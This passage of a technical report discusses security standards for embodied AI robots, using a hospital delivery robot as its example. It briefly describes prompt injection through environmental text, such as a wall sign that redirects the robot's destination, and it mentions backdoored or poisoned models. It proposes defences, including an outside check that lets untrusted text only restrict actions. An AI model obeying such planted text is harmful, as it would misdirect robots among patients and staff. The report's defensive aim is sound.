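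*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* likewise recommends an independent emergency stop, and checks on physical limits, distance from people, authorisation and timeouts before the robot acts. If the hospital robot's onboard sensors and computer can trigger the brakes within 50 milliseconds, the robot stops in 0.64 metres however slow the server is.

The robot can measure delay with its own clock. It timestamps each message, the server returns the timestamp with its command, and the robot calculates how old the command is. *Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation* uses this method in its experiments because it works even if the robot's and server's clocks are not synchronized. A robot that detects a delay of 0.5 seconds could slow to about 0.96 m/s, which would keep its stopping distance at 0.71 metres. The method does not protect against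 a malicious server, which could attach a recent timestamp to a harmful command. Speed and distance limits therefore have to apply to every command, however recent.

### Protections and their costs

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual authentication | Impostors posing as the server or a robot | An intruder inside the genuine server | Managing a separate certificate for every robot |
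| Remote attestation | Use of a server with altered software | Flaws in the approved software | Keeping the list of approved versions current |
| Confidential computing | The server's owner or other customers reading data and weights | Delays and shutdowns | Suitable hardware and slower data transfers |
| Separation of tenants | One customer spying on or slowing another | Attacks through the customer's own accounts | Idle hardware |
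| Short-lived credentials | Long-term use of a stolen login | Misuse before the login expires | Robots lose service if they cannot renew |

Remote attestation lets the robot check what software a server is running before trusting the server. The robot, or a checking service acting for it, sends the server a fresh random number. A security chip in the server signs this number together with digital fingerprints of the software the server has loaded. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list, and the robot connects only if they match. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer. The check can run when a session starts, so it need not delay individual commands.

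A match proves only that the server loaded the approved software. If the approved model contains a backdoor, it will still match. The list also has to change with every legitimate update, or the hospital's robots will not connect to their own server.

In confidential computing, the processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. This suits a hospital that sends images of patients to a rented server, or a manufacturer that wants to keep its model weights secret on a customer's site. Data moving between the main processor and the GPU also needs protection, which adds delay. The server's owner still controls when the program runs, so confidential computing does not prevent an attacker from slowing or stopping it. It is also weaker against someone who can tamper with the hardware, which is easier in a hospital cupboard than in a guarded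 data centre.

The safest way to separate tenants is to give each one its own GPU, but this wastes computing capacity. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* found that π0, when handling four requests together, used 52% of a GPU's main computing units while interpreting images and words, and 15% while producing movements.

A cheaper option is to share the hardware but reserve capacity for known users. Gu and colleagues tested such a system under a flood of requests from fake identities. An overall limit on unauthenticated requests cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. With that reduction, the hospital robot would stop in 0.7 metres instead of 3.1. But the system then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 2.8%. A hospital can avoid these rejections by giving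 every robot its own credentials, as long as nobody steals those credentials.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they would not have fixed Yarbo's cloud, where any valid login could reach every robot. The service also has to check, for each command, whether the user is allowed to control that robot.

### Edge security guidance from ETSI and the ITU

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, uses the term multi-access edge computing (MEC) for servers placed in or near a mobile network. The white paper *MEC Security*, by Li, Granelli and colleagues, covers the protection of buildings and equipment as well as data. According to ETSI (2022), it aims to find where industry approaches to cloud security are insufficient at the edge. ETSI's *Multi-access Edge Computing (MEC); Study on MEC Security* (2024) is a later group report, so it informs standards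 writers but sets no requirements for products. For moving machines, the security topics covered by 5GAA (2023), an association of car and telecom companies, include attestation and the secure transfer of services between edge servers.

The ITU's approved *Guideline on edge computing data security* (X.1648, 2025) analyses threats and advises the different organisations involved in edge computing. According to an abstract of the ITU's draft, moving part of the 5G network closer to users creates new opportunities for eavesdropping.

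ITU's *Cloud computing* (2023), Recommendation Y.3533, approved on 14 December 2023, sets functional requirements for "robotics as a service", in which a cloud provider supports the development, operation and management of robots. It has a short list of requirements for robot modules, platforms, deployment and operation, and a separate clause on security considerations. Its table of contents lists "security and risk management" as an activity of the provider, and lists two activities for the customer, using the service and connecting the robot to the cloud. A hospital that uses such a service also decides which staff receive accounts and which network the robots use, so it cannot leave security entirely to the provider.

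Two ITU drafts concern AI on edge servers. *Security requirements of delivering edge AI on edge computing* (X.sreai-ec), due in October 2027, covers threats to data, models, communication and service availability. It calls for lightweight controls because edge devices often have limited computing power. *Technical requirements for security risk assessment of edge AI in edge computing* (X.sra-eAI, 2026) will set out how to identify and rate such risks, including those that arise when cloud and edge work together. Study Group 17 added this second draft to its programme in June 2026, along with an item on machine learning as a service. The second draft is due in December 2029.

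The abbreviation "eAI" means edge AI in X.sra-eAI but embodied AI in ITU's X.sg-eAI. Both could apply to a hospital robot whose model runs on an edge server. The public summary of X.sreai-ec treats a loss of availability as a disruption to a service, and the summary of X.sra-eAI does not mention availability. Neither summary mentions moving machines, so X.sg-eAI would have to require that a robot can still stop when its server is slow.

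## What should a security standard require?

A security standard for embodied AI systems should assign each duty to the robot's manufacturer, the developer of its AI model, or the organisation that operates it, depending on who can carry it out. Many of the manufacturer's duties are familiar from other connected devices. For robots, the standard should also limit what a model may treat as an instruction and require some protection for bystanders.

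One way to assign the duties is by where an attacker first gets in. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, and record the later damage separately. If a forged Bluetooth message leads to a collision, the failure is in the setup interface, not in the motors, and the manufacturer has to fix it. The table applies this reasoning to the main threats to the hospital robot.

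| Who must act | Requirement | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Each robot shall have its own identity key, in hardware that resists copying | One extracted key opens every robot of the same model |
| Manufacturer | No two robots shall share a password | Default passwords in manuals |
| Manufacturer | The robot shall authenticate anyone who changes its settings or moves it over a network | Open setup links and middleware |
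| Manufacturer | The robot shall start only signed software and models | Planted programs that survive a restart |
| Manufacturer | The robot shall reject unsigned updates and updates older than its current version | Forged updates, and old versions with known flaws |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer shall keep a list of every software part and model in the robot | Flaws in bought-in parts |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer shall publish an end date for security updates and supply them until then | Robots left without fixes |
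| Model developer | The developer shall record where the model and its training data came from | Backdoors |
| Model developer | Words in the robot's surroundings shall not give it new tasks | Prompt injection |
| Operator | Each user shall have an account with only the rights the job needs | Shared or stolen logins |
| Operator | The operator shall keep logs outside the robot and name someone to act on alarms | Attacks that look like breakdowns |
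| Operator | The operator shall erase the robot's data and cancel its credentials before disposal | Secrets left in second-hand robots |
| Manufacturer and operator | The robot shall store images of bystanders only after a defined event | Recording of people who never agreed to it |

Many of these have a counterpart in TS 103 645, the security baseline that ETSI publishes for consumer devices such as smart locks and cameras. It contains 69 provisions on cybersecurity, of which 30 are mandatory (some only for devices with a particular feature) and 39 are recommendations. One recommendation is that a device should require authentication before anyone uses its functions over a network, and ETSI notes that those functions can include "device actuators", the parts that move. This should be mandatory for robots, although leaving it optional makes sense for a television that shares recorded films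 with the whole household.

### What the manufacturer has to build in

A robot's unique identity depends on a pair of keys, and the private key stays inside a security chip. When the robot connects, the chip signs a random number from the server, as in remote attestation, and the server checks the signature against the certificate the manufacturer issued for that robot. An attacker who takes one robot apart can then impersonate only that robot. But the chip will sign for whatever program controls the robot, so an intruder with root access can use the identity without copying the private key. The server also has to limit what each identity may do, which Shark's cloud did not do.

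ETSI requires each password to be unique to the device or chosen by the user, and preset passwords to be hard to guess by machine. Its examples of bad practice include numbering them ("password1", "password2") and deriving them from a network name that the device broadcasts. The robot also has to limit guesses. At one guess a second, an attacker can try all million six-digit codes in 12 days. At ten guesses an hour, this would take 11 years. But an attacker can also use up the allowed guesses to lock out the hospital's technician.

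Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that runs at start-up. The first program to run cannot be altered after manufacture. It checks the signature on the next program before passing control to it, that program checks the one after, and so on. A program like the one researchers planted on the Go2 would fail the check at the next restart, provided the chain covers the place where it is stored.

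The chain of start-up checks also has to cover the AI model, or an attacker could swap its weights while every program still passed. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, so a computer that checks one gigabyte a second would need 14 seconds. That is acceptable for a robot that restarts once a day. Secure start-up does not stop an attack on a robot that is already running, and it will load signed software that contains a flaw. Universities that write their own software for the robots they buy also need a way to add their own signing keys.

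To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company. The robot holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so extracting it from a robot doesn't help a forger. However, an old update still has a valid signature, and an attacker could use one to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed. To prevent this, the robot keeps a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, and installs an update only if

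version of the update ≥ minimum version.

The robot should raise the counter only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise a failed update could leave it with no software it is allowed to run. If a new release is faulty, the manufacturer has to reissue the older code under a higher number. Neither the signature nor the counter helps if someone steals the signing key or the manufacturer signs a faulty update.

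A parts list, or software bill of materials, records every component and its version. When someone publishes a flaw in a component, the manufacturer can search its lists and find the affected robots within minutes. ETSI calls such a list a precondition for monitoring flaws but does not require one. For a robot, the list should also include each AI model, its fingerprint and the base model it came from, as well as safety controllers bought from other companies, such as the SICK unit in MiR's carts. The list can't reveal flaws that nobody has found, and a backdoored model would appear in it under its ordinary name.

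A support period is the minimum time for which the manufacturer will supply security updates. ETSI requires manufacturers to publish it, but publication alone is not enough. In *Smart Device Security Rules Feedback*, Thomas told the Australian government that the rules he was commenting on would let a manufacturer publish a period and still design a product that cannot accept updates. A robot standard should therefore require manufacturers to publish the support period, provide a working update mechanism and deliver fixes.

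The hospital may want to keep the robot after support ends. For a device that can't receive updates, ETSI recommends that the owner be able to disconnect it from the network without losing its main function. A fridge can meet this condition because it stays cold without the internet, but a robot whose model runs on an edge server can't. Its manufacturer should have to state what the robot can do offline, so that a buyer can compare the support period with the robot's expected working life.

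### What the model developer owes

The model's developer, which may not be the robot's manufacturer, has the main duty of recording provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from and who changed them. The developer fingerprints each training data set, records which data sets and which base model went into each training run, and signs the record together with the finished model's fingerprint. If someone later discovers that a data set was poisoned, the developer can identify every model built from it, and manufacturers can withdraw those models.

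Provenance records have to include data from robots already in service. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) lists this among the gaps in current practice, because companies use operational data to update models and find it hard to show what happened to that data. A provenance record shortens the investigation after poisoned data is discovered and makes it harder for an outsider to add data anonymously. It doesn't detect poisoned data, because a developer who unknowingly uses such data will record it accurately.

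Limits on what counts as an instruction are harder to write. Liu and colleagues distinguish inputs by their authority and by whether they come from an authenticated user, the environment, stored memory, a software tool, a cloud service or another robot. A system can label each input this way before the model receives it. But a VLA model processes words and images together, and nothing inside it guarantees that it will treat an input according to its label, so a sign on the wall can still influence its output.

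A program outside the model should limit what the robot is allowed to do. For example, when a nurse with a valid login orders a delivery to ward 4, the program records the permitted task and destination and checks every plan against them. If a sign that reads "All deliveries to ward 6" leads the model to change the destination, the program rejects the change.

The robot can't ignore all text in its surroundings, because it has to obey signs such as "Wet floor" and "No entry". A workable rule is that untrusted text may restrict what the robot does but never expand it. Such text can make the robot slow down, take another permitted route or ask for help, but it can't add a destination, a tool or a task. The rule doesn't prevent false warnings from halting the robot, and it doesn't cover altered images that contain no text but can still make the model misjudge a scene.

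### What the operator owes

A laboratory can test a robot before sale, but not how a hospital will run it. A product standard should therefore pair each of the operator's duties with a feature the manufacturer must provide. For example, the hospital cannot give each nurse a separate account if the robot supports only one login. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), already offers guidance to organisations that own and operate AI systems, although the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that its measures are voluntary.

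Access control means that the robot or its server checks each command against the rights of the person who sent it. At the hospital, nurses might order deliveries and technicians change settings, while the manufacturer's support staff get one hour of access each time someone at the hospital approves it. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore found that remote access to robots and their logs is common but that companies arrange it case by case, which increases risk and slows the response to problems. They suggest standard tiers of access. Tiers limit the damage from a stolen login, though the thief can still do anything its owner was allowed to do.

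A log should record who sent each command, which software and model versions were running, and why the robot stopped. An intruder with root access will try to erase these entries. One defence is to link them, so that the fingerprint *h* of each entry depends on the one before:

*h*(*n*) = fingerprint of [*h*(*n* − 1) and entry *n*].

Changing or removing an old entry breaks every later link. However, an intruder could recompute the whole chain, so the robot has to send its entries or the latest fingerprint to another computer every few seconds. Even then, the log is reliable only up to the break-in, because an intruder who controls the robot can write false entries.

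Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. In ETSI's example, a manufacturer notices in data from many devices that updates are failing their authenticity checks. A single hospital would probably see one failed update and try again. But the hospital must decide in advance who will examine a robot that stops for no obvious reason. That person should move people away, cut the robot's network connections, cancel its credentials, and copy the logs before anyone reinstalls the software. The manufacturer needs a working address for reports. ETSI requires it to publish a policy with a contact and a timeline for acknowledging reports. Such a policy would have helped the researcher whose emails Pudu ignored.

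Disposal is easy to neglect. A retired hospital robot may hold maps, Wi-Fi passwords and pictures of patients. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so the data stays until something overwrites it. A quicker and more reliable method is to encrypt everything on the robot from the start with one key in the security chip, then destroy that key when the robot is retired. The hospital also has to cancel the robot's certificate and its registration with the manufacturer.

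ETSI requires a simple way to erase user data from the device, but only recommends one for the manufacturer's cloud. Rebstock and Caras point out that training data is harder to erase than a database entry, because removing it from a model's weights requires retraining or fine-tuning. The hospital should therefore settle before the first delivery whether the manufacturer may train on its recordings.

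### People who never agreed to be recorded

A patient who walks past the robot has not bought it, does not use it and cannot change its settings. Privacy rules for consumer devices mostly do not cover people in this position. ETSI requires manufacturers to tell consumers what personal data a product processes, obtain valid consent where they rely on it, and document the product's sensors for the user, but none of these requirements covers the patient.

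Rebstock and Caras list the questions a standard would have to answer: where a robot stores data about bystanders, who can see that data, how long the robot keeps a record that someone was present, how far away a person has to be to escape detection, and whether the robot should treat a passer-by as "background noise". Cameras and other sensors can pick up faces, conversations and signs of health, so a robot may collect medical information about people who have nothing to do with its task.

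The robot needs its cameras to avoid hitting people, so switching them off is not an option. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore add that the same recording can be harmless in one place and sensitive in another, and that companies tend to keep either too much data or too little. If they keep too little, nobody can reconstruct an accident.

A standard can address both problems by requiring the robot to discard each image after using it to navigate, except for a short buffer that it constantly overwrites. The robot saves the buffer only after a defined event, such as a collision, an emergency stop or a security alarm. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 1.08 million over a ten-hour shift. If two events each cause the robot to save one minute of images, it keeps 3,600, or 0.3%. A tester can check this by having volunteers walk past the robot and then searching its storage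 and outgoing traffic for their images.

The rule must also cover the edge server, which continuously receives pictures from the hospital robot. The rule offers no protection against an intruder who can watch the live video. The few saved minutes may be the most sensitive of the day, since they could show a patient falling. The hospital should restrict who can view them and set a date for deleting them. Blurring faces offers only limited protection, because a robot's other data, such as sound and depth measurements, can also identify people.

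### From an open setup link to a pass-or-fail test

The hospital robot's setup link shows how to turn a threat into a test. Suppose a visitor in the corridor uses Bluetooth to move the robot onto a different Wi-Fi network. The robot then trusts other devices on that network, and the visitor can reach its middleware and motors. The requirement should cover how the robot accepts new Wi-Fi settings, because the attack begins when it accepts them from a stranger.

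A security standard should require that a robot in any state, including factory-new, accept changes to its network settings only from a user it has authenticated using a secret unique to that robot.

*Guideline:* "The manufacturer should design the robot so that its Bluetooth setup link turns on only when someone presses a button on the robot, and turns off again after five minutes."

Following the guideline makes the attack harder, but a manufacturer can meet the requirement without it. For example, the manufacturer might do setup by cable, which needs no button.

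ETSI's test specification for its consumer baseline (ETSI, 2021) fits this case well. It treats configuring network keys as a security-relevant change, which a device may allow only after authentication. The laboratory first checks the manufacturer's documents to confirm that every function that can make such a change has an authentication method that can tell one user from another. A single secret word for all robots, as in UniPwn, would fail this check. The laboratory then tests the real device. For the hospital robot, the trials could look like this.

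| Who tries to change the Wi-Fi network | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Someone with no credential | Robot refuses |
| Someone with a wrong setup code | Robot refuses |
| Someone with the code of another robot of the same model | Robot refuses |
| A nurse with a valid account but no right to change settings | Robot refuses |
| The technician, with a valid credential | Robot accepts |

The trial with another robot's code is an addition that directly reveals the use of shared secrets. The laboratory repeats the trials on a factory-new robot, one in service and one it has just reset, omitting the nurse's trial where the robot has no nurse account yet. It also scans for network connections that the manufacturer's documents don't mention. The robot fails if any trial gives the wrong result or the scan finds such a connection.

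A robot can pass this test and still be open to attack through the same link. In UniBLEed, the manufacturer's cloud would give a robot's real key to any logged-in user, and testing the robot alone might have missed that. The test also doesn't check what an authenticated user can hide in a setup message. UniPwn exploited this kind of unchecked text, so the standard needs a separate requirement that the robot reject malformed input, with its own test.

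### Why the cryptography has to be replaceable

A hospital that buys a robot in 2027 may still be using it in 2037. The robot's signatures and encryption depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough today, but that may change within those ten years. Quantum computers are the best-known reason. In June 2026 the US government sped up its move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such computers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gives federal agencies instructions for making the move. AI is another reason. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST.

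Encrypted data is at risk even before anyone can break the encryption, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it years later. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) notes a warning that foreign actors may already be doing this. For the hospital robot, the threat is to video of patients, which stays sensitive for decades, rather than to steering commands, which are worthless by then. Signatures are safe until someone breaks the signature method, but after that an attacker can forge updates that the robot will install.

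Replaceable cryptography means the manufacturer can change the cryptographic method without changing the hardware. Each signed file names the method it uses, and the robot keeps a list of methods it accepts. A signed update can add a new method to the list and remove an old one. The manufacturer must make the change before anyone breaks the old method, because afterwards the robot can't tell a genuine update from a forged one. The manufacturer must also remove the old method completely, or an attacker will keep using it.

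Cryptography is hard to replace in the first program that runs during secure start-up, because nobody can alter that program after manufacture. The manufacturer can build two cryptographic methods into it from the beginning, one of them post-quantum, and leave spare memory and computing power for larger keys and signatures. ETSI recommends but does not require that cryptographic methods be replaceable. For devices that can't receive updates, it advises an intended lifetime no longer than that of their cryptography. A robot standard could require the manufacturer to switch a production robot to a new signature method through an ordinary update, then show that the robot rejects an update signed with the old one.

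### What form should the standard take?

A single baseline for all robots is easy to understand and hard to evade. It would also have prevented many known break-ins, which exploited missing logins and shared keys. But it has to be affordable for the cheapest product. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the European Standard that corresponds to TS 103 645, is meant to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", not prolonged or sophisticated ones.

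A standard could instead set levels by risk, but it would then need a way to measure risk. Kinetic energy is not enough, because it leaves out privacy and the number of robots one attacker can reach. A 100-kilogram hospital robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 113 joules, roughly 600 times the 0.18 joules of a 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second. But one attacker may have been able to access hundreds of thousands of Shark vacuums, some with cameras in people's homes. A manufacturer can also argue for a lower level than its product warrants, or raise the risk later with an update. It seems better to set a baseline for every robot and add requirements based on facts a tester can establish, such as whether the robot can injure someone or whether one account can command a whole fleet.

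A standard can prescribe techniques or outcomes. ETSI prefers outcomes because they leave manufacturers free to choose their own solutions, and it warns that detailed advice on cryptography can quickly become obsolete. Companies seem to agree. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, whose white paper draws on a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives, report that industry wants clarity and common expectations on data governance, without rigid rules.

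Requirements that specify only an outcome can be too loose, however. ETSI requires a device to verify network updates "via a trust relationship", and it accepts being on a password-protected network as one such relationship. A robot could meet that provision without checking any signature, and an intruder on a hospital's Wi-Fi might then be able to supply an update. Another mandatory provision reads "Security updates shall be timely", and two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a fix after five months was timely. ETSI's explanatory text mentions 90 days as the convention for software fixes. A checkable version would be "The manufacturer shall release a fix within 90 days of receiving a report of a flaw that lets an unauthenticated person move the robot."

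The fixed deadline may lead a manufacturer to rush a fix that needs weeks of safety testing. The standard could allow a temporary measure, such as disabling the affected feature, to count within the 90 days. The experience of BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, suggests that vague requirements cause more problems than fixed ones. Its *TR-03173 Amendments for Conformance Assessments* exists because ETSI's baseline and test specification were too generic for assessors to use without further detail. Requirements should state an outcome precisely enough to test, and guidelines can then describe techniques that achieve it.

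Security requirements for robots could go in a dedicated standard or in additions to existing ones. ETSI chose additions for home internet gateways. Its *Cyber Security (CYBER); Cyber Security for Home Gateways* (2023) adapts the consumer test specification to a separate set of gateway requirements, so manufacturers and laboratories can reuse what they already know. Additions are also quicker to write and less likely to contradict the original standard.

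ETSI's consumer baseline is a poor foundation for securing a hospital robot because it excludes devices intended mainly for healthcare or industry. It also has no provisions on the provenance of AI models or on what a model may treat as an instruction. A dedicated standard could cover all robots and still borrow from ETSI, by adopting its provisions on passwords, updates and key storage by reference and making authentication before movement mandatory. Its drafters could then focus on the model and bystanders, where they have much less existing material to use.

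## What if security measures and physical safety conflict?

Security measures limit who can control a robot, but some safety measures only work if anyone can use them. Manufacturers can avoid most conflicts by keeping the functions that prevent injury small, on board and separate from the software that connects to networks. This works for a wheeled robot, which is usually harmless once it stops. It is much harder for a robot that walks or holds a patient, because stopping safely depends on complex software. Little research covers both security and physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity.

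### Emergency stop or denial of service?

An emergency stop has to work for a visitor who has never seen the robot, so it can't require a password. But if it also works over a network without authentication, a stranger can halt every robot in the building. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) found that a single network message could trigger the emergency stop of the Raven II, a remotely operated surgical robot, and prevent the surgeon from using it. Trend Micro's *Demonstrating Command Injection and E-Stop Abuse Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* describes a similar attack that kept the remote controls of cranes and hoists out of service.

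The hospital robot should therefore have two kinds of stop. A red button on its body needs no login, because anyone who misuses it has to be there in person and can stop only one robot. A remote stop should require authentication, and only a few accounts should be able to stop the whole fleet. The hospital could also install wall buttons with their own credentials, so that a nurse can stop a robot from the next room without logging in.

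If a robot stops when it loses its link, an attacker can halt it by jamming the signal, and authentication can't prevent this. The hospital has to accept this risk, because a robot that keeps driving without a link is more dangerous.

### Patching or keeping the safety certificate?

A safety certificate covers the version of a machine that the assessor examined. If a security patch changes that version, the manufacturer may have to repeat part of the assessment. Until that is done, a hospital using the machine has to choose between leaving a known security flaw unpatched and relying on a safety function that nobody has rechecked.

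Separating the AI software from the safety software avoids much of this problem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, to run AI software and critical functions separately. With this design, a manufacturer could patch the AI software and compare digital fingerprints to show that the safety program is unchanged. The assessor would still have to check that the patch can't delay the safety program or corrupt the data it receives.

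Separating safety components from the rest of the system doesn't help if the flaw is in a safety component, as with the SICK controller in MiR's carts. While the manufacturer retests a fix, the hospital can disconnect the controller from the network or lower the robot's top speed.

### Delays and locked-out operators

Encryption adds very little to the time a robot needs to stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) set up a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell at Siemens. When someone crosses a light curtain on the cell's open side, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless stop command.

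| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Controller decides | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of up to 192 ms |
| Robot processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this assumes the message arrives normally. With the full timeout, the total is about 1.27 seconds. The standard formula for placing light curtains assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain must be at least 2 metres from the robot. The extra delay from full 5G protection would add only about 2 millimetres to that distance.

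The wireless safety protocol in this cell, PROFIsafe, uses message numbers, timeouts and checksums to detect accidental errors. A checksum contains no secret, so an attacker can calculate a valid one for a forged message. The link therefore needs authentication as well. Typing a code takes several seconds, so operators should log in before work starts and never have to do so to stop the robot.

Locking out an operator is a harder decision. Suppose a technician is steering the hospital robot out of a lift when security software flags the login as possibly stolen. Cutting the connection could leave the robot between the doors, but keeping it could leave an intruder in control. The robot could instead slow to 0.3 metres per second, refuse new destinations, continue to accept stop commands and call a second person to take over. If nobody responds within 30 seconds, it could clear the doorway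 using its own sensors and park. An intruder could move it at most 9 metres in that time. A surgical robot can't park in the middle of an operation, so staff beside the patient have to be ready to take over.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

A walking robot falls over when it loses power, whereas conventional machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless. The robot's safe state is a balanced standstill, which its software has to maintain continuously. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

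Researchers cut the G1 robot's connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. For comparison, a conventional emergency stop that cuts power through two monitored switches has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. No one can calculate this rate for the G1, because the failure rate of its balancing software is unknown. Stopping too abruptly, or with one foot in the air, can also cause the robot to fall.

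The gap is also a security problem because the program that received the stop command ran on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, alongside the balancing software. UniBLEed gave attackers root access to the computer that controls movement in the same model, so an attacker with that access might also be able to disable the safe stop.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied when a G1 can stop safely while it fetches an object from a conveyor. They replayed positions from the task in simulation and triggered a stop routine that returns the robot to a standing pose. Stopping from about 27% to 35% of the positions led to a collision or a fall. Stopping was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and typically its upper body hit something on the way to the standing pose.

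The team then trained a monitor to recognise these positions. On data from the real robot, it caught 94.1% of the unsafe positions but also flagged 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 positions, 353 of them unsafe, it would miss about 21 and raise about 194 false alarms. In simulation, a stricter setting caught more than 99% of the unsafe positions but flagged 38% of the safe ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that 99% detection meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a reliability rating for safety functions. Ding and two of his co-authors also worked on the monitor, but their later paper cautions that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument. This caution seems justified, since the 99% figure does not account for hardware faults or attacks. The monitor is also specific to one task and one stop routine, so patching either could require retraining and retesting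 it.

Four-legged robots can sometimes fail more gently. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, its robot's emergency stop makes the joints resist movement, and the robot may sink to the ground. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises allowing up to about 1 metre for stopping on flat ground, and more on slopes.

A gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load, but one that stays closed may trap someone's hand. A robot that lifts patients should keep enough power and control on board to lower the patient onto a bed. Some robots also cannot stop whenever a person comes close. An interviewee in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that a humanoid's main value is that it touches things.

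ISO is preparing a standard for robots that have to balance, but it would not cover a walking hospital robot. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out medical robots.

### What should the hospital robot do?

The hospital robot has wheels and does not fall when it stops, so it has more options. The right response depends on which of its parts can still be trusted. If only the link has dropped, the robot can rely on its onboard navigation. If someone may have tampered with the model, none of the model's outputs should reach the motors.

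| | The link drops | The model may be compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Slow down at once, then creep to a parking place | Brake and stay still |
| Arm | Discard the remaining actions, hold the tray, then retract slowly | Hold still and keep the grip until staff arrive |
| Doorway or lift | Clear it using onboard sensors | Staff release the brakes and push the robot clear |
| Restart | After an authenticated reconnection and a fresh look at the scene | After staff restore and test a trusted model |

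Short gaps in Wi-Fi are normal, and a robot that stopped after each one would be useless. Slowing down first gives the connection time to return. At 0.3 metres per second, with the onboard brakes described earlier, the robot can stop in less than 4 centimetres. Ding and colleagues require a manual reset after every stop in their cell. For a hospital robot that loses its link several times a shift, it seems reasonable to require a reset only after an emergency stop, a collision or a suspected attack.

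If one robot's model looks suspicious, other robots with the same model may be affected. Halting them all on weak evidence would give attackers another way to stop the fleet. The hospital could instead limit the other robots' speed, disable their arms and have staff carry urgent medicines until someone has checked the model's fingerprint. This check would not detect a backdoor in the approved model.

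### Limits outside the model

The usual remedy is a small, independent safety function that limits speed, force and reach whatever the model commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when the machine approaches a limit. Engineers can check the simpler controller thoroughly, whereas complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

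A safety filter intervenes more gently, by changing the model's command as little as possible. Let *h* be the remaining safety margin, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum allowed. The filter chooses the command closest to the model's that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a constant that the designer sets. The robot may therefore approach at no more than γ*h*, and its permitted speed falls to zero as the margin runs out. If the hospital robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², γ can be at most 1.33 per second. The robot then begins to slow 1.1 metres before the limit, twice the distance it would need with full braking.

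*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to the VLA model π0.5 and tests it in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, hand moves without rotating | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| No collision, full hand movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, hand moves without rotating | 50.9% | 68.1% |
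| Task completed, full hand movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The correction took only 0.356 milliseconds per step. Tasks succeeded more often on average because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path. But in the longest tasks with full hand movement, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Filters can push an arm into positions that were not in its model's training data, and the model may then behave erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this effect with more varied training demonstrations.

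AEGIS comes with a mathematical proof that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of the full-movement episodes had a collision. The proof assumes that the filter has the obstacle's exact position, but the system sometimes misidentified the obstacle or got its position wrong. The filter also did not protect other parts of the arm, which could hit things. *VLPSA* (2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extend protection beyond the hand.

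*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested how well a filter works with perfect information by giving it an exact simulator. Safety improved by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, which left 8.6% unsafe even with perfect information.

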